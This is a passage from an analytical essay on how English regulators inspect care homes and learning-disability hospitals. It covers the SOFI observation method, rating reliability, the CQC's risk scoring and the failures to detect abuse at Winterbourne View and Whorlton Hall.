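The Commission for Social Care Inspection's *See me, not just the dementia* (2008) describes the original method. An inspector watches up to five people for up to two hours, usually over lunch. Before starting, the inspector explains to residents and visitors what is going on. The inspector sits in lounges, dining rooms or corridors, but never in bathrooms or bedrooms. If the observation upsets someone and reassurance doesn't help, the inspector moves elsewhere or stops.

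Every five minutes, the inspector records three things about each person:

- Mood, which can be positive, passive, negative (distressed or agitated), withdrawn or asleep. If the person's mood changes during the five minutes, the inspector records the most positive one.
- Engagement, which can be with people, animals, a task or an object.
- Staff contact, which can be positive (warm or friendly), neutral (concerned only with a task) or negative (cold, disrespectful or childish). The inspector records every contact.

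Watching five people for two hours produces 120 sets of codes. In a shorter, invented example, an inspector spends 40 minutes watching Joan, a resident with advanced dementia who no longer speaks.

| Time | What happens | Mood | Engaged with | Staff contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.00 | Joan sits at the table and watches people come in | Passive | Nothing | None |
| 12.05 | A care worker asks if she wants gravy, and she nods | Passive | People | Neutral |
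| 12.10 | She eats with her fingers and smiles | Positive | Task | None |
| 12.15 | A care worker scolds her for eating like a baby. She looks upset, then goes back to her food and smiles | Positive | People, task | Negative |
| 12.20 | A care worker takes her half-full plate without a word, and she cries out | Negative | Nothing | Negative |
| 12.25 | She goes on crying and nobody comes | Negative | Nothing | None |
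| 12.30 | She slumps and doesn't react to noise | Withdrawn | Nothing | None |
| 12.35 | Another care worker holds her hand and sings, and she smiles | Positive | People | Positive |

Staff had contact with Joan in four of the eight periods, which is about normal. When the Commission's inspectors used SOFI to watch 424 people in 100 care homes, staff communicated with them in 44% of periods. But only one of Joan's four contacts was positive and two were negative, compared with 64% positive and 8% negative in those homes.

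At 12.15 Joan was upset, but the inspector had to record her mood as positive because she smiled later in the same five minutes. The mood column can therefore miss a brief distressing event, which will appear only in the record of staff contacts. At 12.25 the SOFI codes show distress and no staff contact, but a mapper could have recorded that Joan was crying for help and nobody answered.

Averages can also mislead. A mapper might score Joan's mood and engagement as 1, 1, 3, 1, −3, −3, −1 and 3, which gives an average of 0.25. A woman who was neither happy nor unhappy all through lunch would score about the same. The order of the scores is more useful because it shows that Joan was content until her mood dropped, when somebody took her plate.

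### From codes to a judgement

Inspectors use SOFI codes to decide what to ask about, and the codes do not lead automatically to a rating. Given Joan's codes, an inspector would check her care plan to see whether she needs more time to eat, and her weight chart to see whether she is losing weight. If staff also took plates from two of the other four residents, the inspector would ask how many people were on duty. Inspectors discuss what they saw with staff and managers, and the observations can also support legal action against a home.

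The current version, SOFI 2, is for anyone who finds it hard to describe their care. The Care Quality Commission's *Short observational framework for inspection* explains that inspectors use the data in a judgement only if other evidence corroborates it. This is sensible, because a resident may be withdrawn after a bad night, and two hours over lunch is a small part of the week.

But the rule is only as reliable as the other evidence. If an inspector sees a rough restraint and then finds a calm description of it in the notes, the notes don't count against what the inspector saw, because staff wrote them. Letting them settle the matter would repeat the mistake of the assessors at Stafford, who gave the trust's documents more weight than its patients' survey answers. A second observation, or an account from a relative or another resident, would be safer corroboration.

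Inspectors also don't use SOFI everywhere. The Welsh regulator, Care Inspectorate Wales, does not use it in services with only a few people, according to its *SOFI* (2023). Many people with learning disabilities live in small homes like these. In Scotland, one inspection team aimed to use SOFI 2 in 98% of its inspections of care homes for older people by March 2018, up from 60%, according to NHS Education for Scotland's *Supporting the use of the short observational framework for inspection (SOFI 2)* (2019).

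### Would two inspectors record the same thing?

If SOFI codes depend on who is watching, they are not much better than an inspector's general impression. All SOFI inspectors take a two-day course, but neither the Commission's account of the method nor the CQC's page gives a figure for how often two inspectors watching the same person agree. The University of Bradford's *Short Observational Framework for Inspection (SOFI 2)* warns that SOFI is not a research tool and was not designed to track changes over time. The evidence is somewhat better for Dementia Care Mapping, the method SOFI came from. *A personhood and citizenship training workshop for care home staff* cites other researchers' reports that it is valid and reliable.

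Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The allowance for chance agreement matters a lot when one of the codes is rare. Suppose two inspectors watch the same 100 staff contacts and each marks eight as negative, but only four of these are the same contacts. They agree on 92 of the 100 contacts, but would have agreed on about 85 if they had handed out their eight negative codes at random. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85), or about 0.46 using unrounded figures. The inspectors mostly agree about ordinary care but disagree about half of the contacts each marked as negative, and bad care is what a regulator most needs to find.

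Observers can rate care more consistently from a recording. In *Nurturing Attentiveness*, Backhouse and Green separately rated films of staff giving personal care to people with advanced dementia, using scales for engagement and resistance to care. Their average agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.73 to 0.91. They could also settle disagreements by watching the film again, which an inspector in a dining room cannot do.

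### What staff do while an inspector watches

The Commission accepted that care staff try to do better when observed. It argued that they soon forget the observer, and that a poor team cannot keep up an improvement for two hours, especially over a busy lunch. It based these claims on inspectors' feedback and experience with Dementia Care Mapping, and did not measure the effect of observation.

Its own results give the argument some support. The Commission left out homes facing legal action, so most of the 100 homes in its study were rated adequate or good, and staff knew an inspector was there. Even so, in 11 of the homes at least one resident received mostly cold or disrespectful contact, or as much of it as of every other kind. In one home this happened to four of the five people observed.

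Staff may have behaved like this in front of an inspector because they saw nothing wrong with it. Someone who habitually talks to old people as if they were toddlers has no reason to stop when an official arrives, unlike someone who hits them. Staff at Winterbourne View knew they had to hide their abuse. According to Flynn, as a support worker poured cold water over Simone outdoors, a colleague said they needed to shut the curtains.

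SOFI would therefore have worked better at Stafford than at Winterbourne View. An inspector who watched five patients over lunch on a Stafford ward could have seen staff leave meals out of reach and take them away untouched. Even on their best behaviour, the nurses could not have hidden this, because there were too few of them.

An inspector who spent two hours on the right ward at Winterbourne View would have had about a 39% chance of being there during a restraint, if restraints happened at random during waking hours. But with an inspector watching, staff would probably have restrained the patient more gently or waited. They also committed some of the worst abuse in bathrooms and bedrooms, where inspectors using SOFI don't go.

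Panorama's footage shows Graham, a support worker who repeatedly abused Simone, reading to patients from a book about underwater volcanoes. An inspector using SOFI could have recorded this as a positive contact, but would have been more likely to notice how bored the patients were. Their boredom did not prove abuse, but it was a sign that the hospital was not providing the treatment it charged for.

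### Talking with people who do not use speech

Many patients at Winterbourne View could describe the abuse but had difficulty getting anyone to believe them. The parents of one patient, Simone, thought her account must be false because what she described "wasn't allowed", according to the blog The Small Places (2011). Prosecutors can be just as doubtful. The blog describes a 2009 case in which they chose not to prosecute a serious assault on a man with mental health problems because of a psychiatric report about him.

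Observers can learn to recognise how people who do not speak communicate. In *Communicating with people living with dementia who are nonverbal*, researchers coded films second by second for gaze, facial expression, sounds, gestures, touch and imitation. Inspectors don't have time to do this, but they can ask a relative what a person does when frightened, then watch what happens as different members of staff approach. If the person turns away from only one of them, they may be afraid of that member of staff, which policy documents would not show.

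Picture-based aids such as Talking Mats help some people to say more. The person places picture symbols on a mat under a scale that runs from good to bad. The answers depend on which pictures the inspector brings, so a set that covers only food and outings will not prompt answers about night staff or being held down. If a member of staff has to interpret, the inspector is relying on the provider again.

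Inspection teams sometimes include people with lived experience of care, whom regulators call experts by experience. They talk to residents, look around and write a report. Residents may tell these visitors things they would not tell an official, though frightened residents may still say nothing.

Former staff have less to fear from speaking out. The psychologist Glynis Murphy reviewed the CQC's failure to detect abuse at another hospital, Whorlton Hall. According to the charity the Challenging Behaviour Foundation, her first review listed interviews with former short-term staff among the methods that might have exposed the abuse. Winterbourne View had many such former staff because its turnover was high.

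One Winterbourne View staff member left at the end of October 2009, after a few weeks in the job. She had told the manager about a restraint in which a colleague seemed to be winding up the patient. The rest of the staff found out that she had complained, and Flynn records that she then told the company she had seen other things but was too scared to describe them. The CQC's inspectors arrived six weeks later, on a date they had announced in advance. They could have asked for the names of everyone who had left that autumn and phoned them.

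Some former employees have grudges, so an inspector should not treat one angry call as proof. But a grudge is unlikely to explain why several people who left at different times describe the same colleague doing the same thing. Former staff can also tell an inspector which shift to visit and which records to read.

### How abuse comes to light

Murphy's second review, which the CQC published in December 2020, included a search of international research on how abuse of adults with learning disabilities and autistic people comes to light. Mills & Reeve's *CQC inspections and regulation of Whorlton Hall* (2022), a law firm's summary, reports her finding that much of this abuse comes to light because people who use the service tell someone. Relatives and staff whistleblowers expose some of the rest, and both groups describe complaining as distressing and difficult. Murphy also found that staff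 and residents were not always clear about what counted as abuse.

Researchers can only study abuse that somebody has discovered, so this finding probably overstates how well disclosure works. Studies are much less likely to include people who cannot tell anyone and have no visitors. Still, the finding is a good reason for inspectors to spend more time talking to residents and less time reading policies. Murphy thought the CQC had become too concerned with process and was missing unhealthy cultures in places whose paperwork looked adequate.

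She made five recommendations, two of them about ratings (Care Quality Commission, 2020). She said the CQC should not rate a service "good" or "outstanding" if it frequently restrained or isolated people, or if it could not show that it supported whistleblowers. The restraint rule has a weakness, because a service that records fewer restraints will look better whether or not it carries out fewer.

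Murphy also wanted the CQC to try out two tools. One was the Group Home Culture Scale, an Australian questionnaire that asks staff how their team works and how it regards residents. It goes to everyone on the team, whereas managers fill in a self-assessment once, perhaps with help from head office. Staff who want to hide abuse can lie on the questionnaire, but they would have to coordinate their answers, and a few honest answers from new employees would stand out. The other was a quality-of-life tool, still in development at the time, which Murphy hoped would move the CQC from assessing a service's processes to assessing what life was like for the people in it.

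Her last recommendation was for guidelines on when the CQC should gather evidence by overt or covert surveillance.

The CQC's board welcomed the review and said it would consider how to act on the recommendations. The CQC added that it was already trialling new tools. By 2026 no published evaluation seems to have shown whether either of the tools Murphy named can distinguish abusive services from decent ones. Testing this would be difficult, but the CQC could give the questionnaire to staff at many services, without showing inspectors the results, and see over the next few years whether abuse came to light more often at services with poor scores.

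### Five weeks as a colleague

Joe Casey's filming at Winterbourne View was journalism, but it can also be judged as a method of inspection. Its most obvious advantage was time. If he worked 36 hours a week, he spent about 180 hours at the hospital, 90 times as long as a SOFI observation. He could also go into bathrooms and bedrooms, and staff talked to him as a colleague.

The conversations were as revealing as the assaults. A senior support worker told Casey that the way to get a woman out of bed was to be as annoying as possible and then drag her. He also said he had once accidentally put the leg of a chair on Simone's arm, which left extensive bruising. No inspector would have heard this, and a written record of the bruise would probably have given another cause.

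Casey also saw that staff planned some restraints and provoked others by tormenting patients until they reacted. Restraint records usually leave this out because they begin with the patient's aggression. He saw staff give nurses false accounts too. One evening, staff threw water at Simone and told the charge nurse that she had got soaked doing a handstand. The nurse seemed amused and did nothing.

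Casey's five weeks of filming also showed that many staff were involved. If he had filmed only one support worker slapping a patient, Castlebeck could have blamed one bad employee. His footage showed staff abusing patients and nurses ignoring it, and 11 members of staff later pleaded guilty.

Patients suffered serious harm while Casey gathered this evidence. He helped to drag the woman from her bed. He recalled Simone looking at him while others attacked her, because he was the only person not doing anything. If he left after his five weeks, about seven more weeks passed before South Gloucestershire Council received its copy of the BBC's letter. A regulator could hardly justify leaving patients with these staff for that long. It would probably have to step in after the first serious assault, and would therefore have much less evidence of the extent of the abuse.

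### The cameras the police asked for

Sixteen months before Casey started work, a police investigator wrote to Winterbourne View about two patients' damaged teeth. He recommended CCTV and warned that without cameras he would have to "seriously reconsider" how the police investigated incidents there.

The hospital's managers, the CQC and the commissioners still rejected the idea on grounds of privacy and dignity. Flynn's account of the discussion does not mention anyone asking the patients or their families. The hospital's concern for privacy was selective, since it was already keeping patients out of their bedrooms during the day.

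In February 2010 a nurse reported to the police that a member of staff had allegedly punched a patient twice in the back, grabbed him by the ears and pushed him to the floor. They had been arguing about whether the patient would eat with the others in the dining room. The patient gave a video interview, and the member of staff denied the allegation. The police took no further action because they lacked evidence, which a camera in the dining room might have supplied.

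Film can provide evidence of abuse even when the victim cannot. Bridget Rees, a care home resident with Alzheimer's disease, depended on staff for all her needs. In December 2013 a care worker was filmed verbally abusing and manhandling her. The care worker went to prison for four months for wilful neglect, according to the law firm Shoosmiths (2014).

Cameras might not have stopped the abuse at Winterbourne View. Staff who thought of shutting the curtains would also have worked out where the cameras were. Lintern (2020) reported in the Independent article *Care watchdog developing plans to use undercover surveillance to identify abuse* that Murphy's second review referred to an Essex hospital whose own CCTV had captured abuse. The cameras there provided evidence but evidently did not deter everyone.

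Somebody also has to watch the footage, and four cameras running all the time would record 672 hours a week, far more than anyone could review. A reviewer could instead watch half an hour around each restraint in the hospital's records, which would take 12 hours for 24 restraints. Adding some randomly chosen half-hours would show whether staff were restraining patients without recording it. Castlebeck could not have been trusted to review the footage alone, because its managers had already failed to act on a detailed email from one of their own nurses.

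### Privacy and the law

Cameras can record residents undressing, crying and arguing in the place where they live. Many residents cannot consent to a camera, and some might find one frightening. Staff also have a claim to privacy, though a weaker one at work. Recordings can also leak, and residents would then lose the dignity that the cameras were meant to protect.

Medical Independent's *HIQA not planning covert surveillance despite UK expert report* (2021) quotes Murphy's reply that "the right not to be abused surely trumps the right to privacy". Human rights law partly supports her, because it permits justified interference with private life but allows no exceptions to the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment. However, a hidden camera invades the privacy of everybody in the room even when there is no abuse to protect them from.

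Whether the trade is worth making therefore depends on how likely abuse is. In the earlier invented example of combining warning signs, a hospital with one sign had about a 9% chance of being abusive. A regulator that secretly filmed every such hospital would film about ten decent ones for each abusive one. If it waited for three independent signs, it would film about two decent hospitals for every five abusive ones.

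Murphy's test was similar. She thought covert surveillance would very rarely be justified, but might be needed where abuse was highly likely, for example after repeated allegations, and there was no other way to get the evidence. By the end of 2010, Winterbourne View would probably have met the first condition, but it would not have met the second because the CQC had not yet tried phoning Terry Bryan, the nurse who had written to it.

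The law limits what a regulator could film. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 governs covert surveillance by public bodies, and it reserves hidden devices in people's living quarters mainly for the police and similar agencies. A care home bedroom probably counts as living quarters, so a regulator with ordinary surveillance powers might be able to hide a camera in a lounge, with authorisation, but not in a bedroom, where residents are most often alone with staff. An inspector who took a job as a support worker, as Casey did, would need a separate authorisation.

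Kate Terroni, then the CQC's chief inspector of adult social care, told Lintern that the CQC already used footage from families and from providers' own cameras. She said it might develop guidelines on gathering its own footage, but would not make significant changes without consulting providers and the people who use services. The CQC does not appear to have published such guidelines since.

HIQA, which regulates health and social care in Ireland, said in 2021 that it had "no plans" to use covert surveillance in centres for disabled or older people. Just over 70% of its 2019 inspections of residential centres for disabled people were unannounced. HIQA had noted that a stranger's sudden arrival can be hard on some residents, and that in such cases inspectors may give notice or change the time of their visit.

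## The rebuilt inspection system and the abuse it still missed

The government began rebuilding hospital inspection in 2013. The new regime was the centrepiece of its response to Francis's second inquiry, according to Alliance Manchester Business School's *CQC inspection regime having an impact but there is room for improvement*. The CQC appointed a chief inspector of hospitals, Sir Mike Richards, and sent large teams of specialists to observe care in person. In the Healthcare Commission's earlier checks, assessors could pass a hospital on hygiene without seeing a ward.

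Each team included doctors, nurses, managers and experts by experience as well as CQC staff. Groups of three to five inspectors each took one service, and they met twice a day to compare findings. They asked whether the service was safe, effective, caring, responsive to people's needs and well led, and rated it outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate on each question. The CQC then combined these ratings into one for the hospital and one for the whole trust, and published them.

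The CQC could not do this everywhere at once, because it had about 1,400 inspectors for 49,528 places that provided care, or one for every 35. It therefore also needed a way to decide which to visit first.

### Predicting which hospitals were bad

The CQC responded with a set of risk scores called Intelligent Monitoring, which it developed with the consultants McKinsey & Company. For each NHS trust it collected about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, surveys and reports from whistleblowers. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk.

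risk score = total of the trust's indicator scores ÷ (2 × number of indicators that apply to it) × 100

Suppose 100 indicators apply to a trust, and seven show elevated risk while the other 93 show no risk. The score is 14 ÷ 200 × 100 = 7%, just enough to put the trust in the riskiest of six bands. Every indicator had the same weight, so a worrying death rate counted no more than a low rate of flu vaccination among staff.

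The CQC had promised to inspect every trust in the first round, whatever its score, so researchers could compare the scores with inspectors' findings at both risky and supposedly safe trusts. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, did this for the first 103 inspections. Inspectors rated 39 of the 50 trusts (78%) in the three riskier bands as inadequate or requiring improvement. They gave the same ratings to 43 of the 53 trusts (81%) in the three safer bands.

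If the CQC had used the bands to predict which trusts were performing poorly, it would have been right 48% of the time, compared with 80% if it had predicted poor performance at every trust. Choosing which trusts to inspect first matters less when inspectors find that most of them are performing poorly.

The scores did somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. Six of the 27 in the top band were inadequate (22%), compared with seven of the other 76 (9%). This difference could be due to chance. If it was real, it was useful for deciding which trusts to visit first, but a regulator that visited only the top band would have missed seven of the 13 inadequate trusts. After 18 inspections, Richards had called the tool a good indicator of where problems were likely to be, though he said the link was not universal, according to Digital Health's *CQC updates trust risk ratings*.

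*Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the CQC's indicators would have predicted its ratings if they had been weighted better. The researchers set the weights with a statistical model. They used 57 indicators for 120 trusts, built the model on the half that the CQC inspected first, and then predicted the ratings of the other half. The model got every rating right in the first half and 24% right in the second, about as many as chance would produce. Guessing "requires improvement" for all 120 trusts would have been right for 74 of them.

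A model with 57 indicators can fit 60 trusts almost perfectly even if the indicators are meaningless, so its failure on the second half doesn't prove that the data were useless. But England had only 156 such trusts, so nobody could have collected many more examples. The researchers also tried machine learning methods and found no useful model.

The scores did no better for general practices (family doctors' surgeries), where there were many more examples. They did not identify any of the 270 practices that inspectors later rated outstanding or the 172 they rated inadequate, according to CCG Alert's *Impact of the CQC on provider performance* (2018), a bulletin for health service managers.

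Patients' accounts may have been a better guide. Intelligent Monitoring included a few measures based on these, such as the share of comments on the CQC's website that its staff judged negative. *Wisdom of patients* (Griffiths and Leaver, 2017) found that combining patient feedback from several sources identified a group of high-risk trusts. This approach is more useful for general hospitals, which treat thousands of patients who can go home and write a review, than for a locked hospital for a dozen people.

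### Would another team have given the same rating?

Griffiths and colleagues could not tell whether the scores or the ratings were wrong. If two inspection teams would have rated the same hospital differently, no score could have reliably predicted its rating.

In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?* (Boyd, Addicott and colleagues, 2016), 286 inspectors rated ten short extracts from earlier CQC reports and decided which of the five questions each extract concerned. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They also simulated group decisions by taking majority votes.

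| | One inspector | Group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Which rating (inadequate to outstanding) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Which question (safe, effective, caring, responsive, well led) | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Inspectors agreed quite well about how good the care was, but much less about which heading it belonged under. Agreement on quality also varied between extracts. On one, 93% of inspectors chose "good", while on another, 51% chose "requires improvement" and 48% "good", so the rating would have depended largely on which inspectors were judging it.

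Some of the disagreement was about how much credit to give for plans. A consultant described a department that had had three "never events" (serious mistakes that proper precautions should always prevent) in six months. A junior doctor could not see how anyone could call it good, but two senior colleagues did, because the steps it had taken afterwards were the best they had seen. CQC policy was to rate current care, not recent efforts to improve it, but some inspectors thought this counterproductive and gave credit for those efforts anyway.

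Ratings were therefore reasonably consistent, at least when inspectors had the same written evidence. But the extracts described things that somebody had already noticed. At a hospital like Winterbourne View, inspectors who all watched staff being kind in a lounge would all wrongly conclude that the service was caring.

### Did care get better?

Between 2015 and 2018, Alliance Manchester Business School and the King's Fund, a health policy charity, ran the first major evaluation of the new regime. The King's Fund's summary, *Impact of the Care Quality Commission on provider performance*, draws on 170 interviews in six parts of England. Providers generally thought the system much better than the one it replaced. Some had used a coming inspection to start useful discussions about quality, while others had focused on getting through it.

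The researchers also looked at routine data on emergency departments, maternity units and general practice prescribing before and after inspections, and found "small and mixed effects". Prescribing improved slightly at practices with poor ratings and worsened slightly at those with good ones. Inspection could have caused these changes, but extreme performers also usually move closer to the average when measured again. An "inadequate" rating made little measurable difference to how many women used a maternity unit.

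Results were less favourable for falls and pressure ulcers, two common harms to hospital patients. In *The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals*, Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson (2019) followed all 155 acute trusts from April 2012 to June 2016 and compared inspections under the new regime with the old regime and with trusts that had no inspection. According to the University of York's *Questions over external NHS inspections*, both harms were becoming less common before the CQC came, and the improvement then slowed. Preparing for an inspection may have taken staff away from preventing these harms, or the trusts may already have made the easiest improvements.

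These studies used only measures that hospitals routinely collect, so they would not have detected the effect of an inspection that stopped a nurse from tormenting a patient. They are evidence that the new regime did not make ordinary care much better, but they don't show whether it was better at finding abuse. The hardest test of that came at a small private hospital in the north of England.

### Whorlton Hall

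Whorlton Hall, near Barnard Castle in County Durham, treated adults with learning disabilities or autism. It had 17 beds according to the BBC's *Whorlton Hall abuse*, or 22 according to the CQC. The company Danshell ran it until Cygnet took over in 2018. In May 2019 Panorama broadcast secretly filmed footage of staff taunting and threatening patients. The Independent's *NHS and care regulator missed care home abuse of vulnerable patients* (2019) reported that six staff joked about times they had deliberately hurt patients, and that experts called the staff's behaviour "psychological torture".

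Sixteen permanent staff were taken off the wards immediately, though the CQC did not suspend them itself, and Whorlton Hall closed. Prosecutors brought 27 charges against nine staff, and in April 2023 a court found four support workers guilty of ill-treatment, according to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *Whorlton Hall trial concludes* (2023).

The CQC inspected the hospital six times before the BBC's warning and once immediately after it. CQC staff also made at least two visits that were not full inspections. CQC's *Cygnet Whorlton Hall* gives the results of all seven inspections except the first.

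| Date | Why the CQC came | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Inspection | "Requires improvement", but the CQC did not publish the report |
| March 2016 | Routine inspection | Good overall, though safety required improvement |
| August 2016 | Concerns about care | Too few staff at times, and one patient in long-term segregation that the hospital had not recognised as such |
| November 2016 | Follow-up | Requires improvement |
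| September 2017 | Routine inspection | Good on all five questions |
| March 2018 | Whistleblowers (unannounced) | Two breaches of regulations, rating unchanged |
| July 2018 | Mental Health Act visit (unannounced) | No issues |
| April 2019 | Visit, not a full inspection | No concerns |
| May 2019 | The BBC's evidence | Inadequate |

CQC's *Cygnet Whorlton Hall* (2019) describes only the two 2018 visits as unannounced. Neither found the abuse, though CQC made the first because whistleblowers had raised concerns about the hospital's culture as well as its staffing.

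The hospital still had its rating from the September 2017 inspection when the BBC's reporter was filming. Inspectors saw staff treating patients kindly and respectfully throughout their visit. They recorded that staff used restraint only as a last resort "because staff were trained in de-escalation practices". At Winterbourne View, almost all the staff whose training records survived had taken such a course.

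Danshell also told the inspectors that it had received no complaints about Whorlton Hall in the previous 12 months. Winterbourne View's staff had told the CQC much the same in 2011, although the care notes recorded complaints from patients. A good hospital can go a year without complaints, but Whorlton Hall had had what the CQC called "significant staffing and management issues" the previous summer.

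The inspectors also cited a year-old survey in which nine patients took part. The CQC's report presented the results as percentages of patients who were happy with the service, ranging from 82% to 87% depending on the question. These figures cannot be shares of nine patients, because seven would be 78% and eight would be 89%. They may have been average scores. The survey was also weak reassurance because it covered only nine people, who depended on staff for everything.

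### The visit that came closest

In March 2018 the whistleblowers had raised concerns about staffing, patients' safety, culture and how the hospital monitored incidents. Inspectors found that some staff worked shifts of up to 24 hours and that managers knew this but had no system for assessing the risk. The hospital depended heavily on temporary staff, and nobody checked whether agency workers' training was up to date.

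These findings were serious, but an inspector could check most of them from rotas and training lists. Culture is harder to check, and the inspectors relied on what people told them about it. According to CQC's *Independent review into regulation of Whorlton Hall announced* (2019), patients said they felt safe and had not experienced aggression. Outside health professionals who treated the hospital's patients also raised no concerns.

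The inspectors had come without notice, acted on a tip from insiders, spoken to patients and asked outsiders for a second opinion. This was a much better inspection than any Winterbourne View had before 2011. It failed because the patients were frightened and the professionals saw only what staff let them see, so neither could provide the missing evidence. Paul Lelliott, the CQC's deputy chief inspector of hospitals, later said "we missed what was really going on" and apologised.

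The abuse may not have begun by March 2018, or may have been less severe then. The BBC's footage is from 2019 and cannot establish when the abuse started. But the whistleblowers' concern about culture suggests that something was already wrong. The CQC did not inspect again for 14 months and left the hospital's rating unchanged, so anyone who looked up Whorlton Hall in that time would have seen it rated "good".

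Other visitors also missed the abuse. Official agencies made at least 100 visits to the hospital in the year before the BBC exposed it. Most visitors probably came to see one patient or discuss one case, and short visits of this kind give little chance to see what happens outside meeting rooms, especially in bedrooms at night.

The best evidence may have been in the hospital's own figures. When the CQC returned in May 2019, it found that staff had physically restrained patients 1,348 times in the previous year, or almost four times a day. Only seven patients were living there by then. Winterbourne View, with 24 beds, had recorded 379 restraints in 2010. Hospitals differ in what they count as a restraint, and a high count may partly reflect honest recording. But the number was rising, and a hospital meant to be reducing restraint should have had to explain the increase.

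In the same inspection, the CQC found the care plans "personalised, holistic and recovery orientated", although it already knew about the BBC's allegations. Inspectors also found that staff did not always follow the plans. In some cases, staff had ignored instructions about the sex of the staff who should observe a patient, or about using Makaton, a system of signs and symbols.

### The report the CQC did not publish

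Barry Stanley-Wilkinson led the August 2015 inspection of Whorlton Hall. His team's draft report would have rated the hospital as requiring improvement, according to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *Independent review into CQC regulation of Whorlton Hall*. The CQC never published the draft. It inspected again seven months later and rated the hospital good.

Stanley-Wilkinson objected at the time through the CQC's internal whistleblowing process. After the Panorama broadcast, the CQC commissioned David Noble to review what had happened. It also released every version of the 2015 findings it could identify, with a table of the changes between them. Noble concluded that the decision not to publish was wrong, both before the 2016 inspection and after the CQC's internal investigation. According to the CQC, he also found that the 2015 inspection had produced no evidence that staff were abusing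 patients at that time.

The draft was therefore not a suppressed exposé. Some of its contents can be inferred from the March 2016 report, which lists what had improved. In August 2015 the grounds contained hazards, few staff had been trained in mental health law, and it was unclear whether there were enough staff to meet patients' needs.

Publishing might still have made a difference. The public record would have shown the hospital's rating go from "requires improvement" to "good", back to "requires improvement" and then to "good" again in just over two years. That pattern is a warning, because it suggests that managers fixed the problems inspectors had listed and then let standards fall. The NHS bodies that bought places there and later inspectors could have asked about it.

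Noble made seven recommendations, including keeping inspectors' notes secure and available and giving inspectors better information on a service before they visit. He also wanted changes to how the CQC handled its own whistleblowers and investigated providers' complaints about inspections. The complaints process matters because companies can use lawyers to contest a bad report, while patients are in no position to object to one that is too favourable.

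### What Murphy recommended

In her first review, published in March 2020, Glynis Murphy examined why the CQC had not recognised the abuse sooner. She found that its staff had followed their procedures, according to CQC (2020). The procedures themselves therefore had to change.

She wanted more unannounced inspections and more in the evenings and at weekends. This was sensible, but the two unannounced visits of 2018 suggest that surprise alone would not have been enough. Her other recommendations dealt more directly with what went wrong at Whorlton Hall:

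- Inspectors should interview patients and families thoroughly, during inspections and between them, with aids such as Talking Mats.
- The CQC should turn the data it already held into a list of "red flags" for services at risk of abuse.
- When a service raised concern, inspectors should be able to go in earlier, without overwhelming evidence, and stay longer.
- Inspectors who uncovered abuse should treat it as probably the "tip of the iceberg".
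- The CQC should stop registering isolated services or letting them expand.

By March 2018 the CQC's files on Whorlton Hall contained several possible warning signs. Whistleblowers had come forward, a registered manager had left at short notice, staff had worked 24-hour shifts, the hospital had relied heavily on agency staff, and it had kept a patient apart from others without recognising that this was long-term segregation. None of these proves abuse, but together they would have justified the longer visit that Murphy had in mind.

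The failure of Intelligent Monitoring is a reason for some caution about red flags. But Intelligent Monitoring averaged 150 measures of everything a large trust did, while Murphy's list would cover a few specific signs at a small number of similar hospitals. A short list could still fail, so the CQC could test one on its old files by counting how many of the hospitals the list would have flagged later turned out to be abusive, and how many abusive hospitals it would have missed.

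The Challenging Behaviour Foundation pointed out that much of the professor's advice to the CQC repeated what family carers had told it eight years earlier, in 2012. The carers had joined the CQC's inspections of 150 services after Winterbourne View. They had recommended unannounced visits at varied times, including early mornings and holidays, and had wanted relatives and people with experience of care on every inspection.

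The CQC accepted the review and gave inspectors guidance on recognising closed cultures. In her second review, Murphy proposed a rule on restraint under which Whorlton Hall could not have kept its "good" rating if anyone had checked the restraint figures.

### Edenfield, and a regulator that fell behind

In September 2022 Panorama broadcast another undercover film, from the Edenfield Centre, a secure mental health unit near Manchester. Its reporter had taken a job as a support worker, as Joe Casey had done 11 years earlier, and filmed staff mocking and mistreating patients. As at Winterbourne View, official visitors had not seen the mistreatment. Edenfield belonged to a large NHS trust, so the problem was not confined to small private companies.

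By then the CQC was inspecting much less. It had stopped routine inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, and its move from separate methods for hospitals, care homes and general practices to a single framework went badly. In 2024 the government asked Penny Dash, who chaired a regional NHS body, to review the regulator. She found that it was carrying out fewer than half as many inspections as before the pandemic and had lost much of its specialist expertise.

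The average age of a CQC rating rose from two years in 2020 to about three years and 11 months in 2024, according to *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings*, which accompanied her review. Whorlton Hall's misleading "good" rating was only 20 months old when the BBC exposed abuse there. In a service that replaces its staff as quickly as Winterbourne View did, a rating almost four years old may describe care given by people who have nearly all left.

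The CQC has since moved back towards its 2013 design. In 2025 Richards returned as its chair, and it appointed chief inspectors for each sector, including its first for mental health. That October it proposed replacing the single framework with a separate one for each kind of service, while keeping the five questions and four ratings. These changes should make inspections more expert and more frequent. However, the inspections of Whorlton Hall did not find the abuse there, although they were expert and frequent by the standards of 2026.

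### Should such hospitals exist at all?

Flynn thought that hospitals of this kind should not exist, and argued that better inspection treats only a symptom. People with learning disabilities tend to be admitted when support nearer home breaks down, and a distant hospital can do little to restore that support. The distance also keeps away relatives who might notice something wrong. Patients stay for months or years under staff who control their visitors, their outings and whether anyone believes them. If this arrangement predictably leads to abuse, inspectors will always have new cases to find.

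Sir Stephen Bubb, who reported on Winterbourne View for the government's reformers and recommended closing such institutions in 2014, told the BBC after Whorlton Hall that they "are by their nature abusive" and that "you don't need more reviews." The CQC conceded part of this in 2019, when Lelliott said that many of these hospitals were not the right place for some of the people they admitted. But he also said that most people in them were receiving good care, which is hard to reconcile with Bubb's view.

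The usual reply is that people are living in these hospitals now, so somebody has to check what happens to them. Whorlton Hall was still open five years after Bubb's recommendation, and Transforming Care, the national programme to move people out, made slow and patchy progress. In 2025 about 2,000 people with learning disabilities or autism were still in mental health hospitals in England. That year Parliament passed a law to restrict their long-term detention, but the government will bring the restriction into force only when there is enough support in the community.

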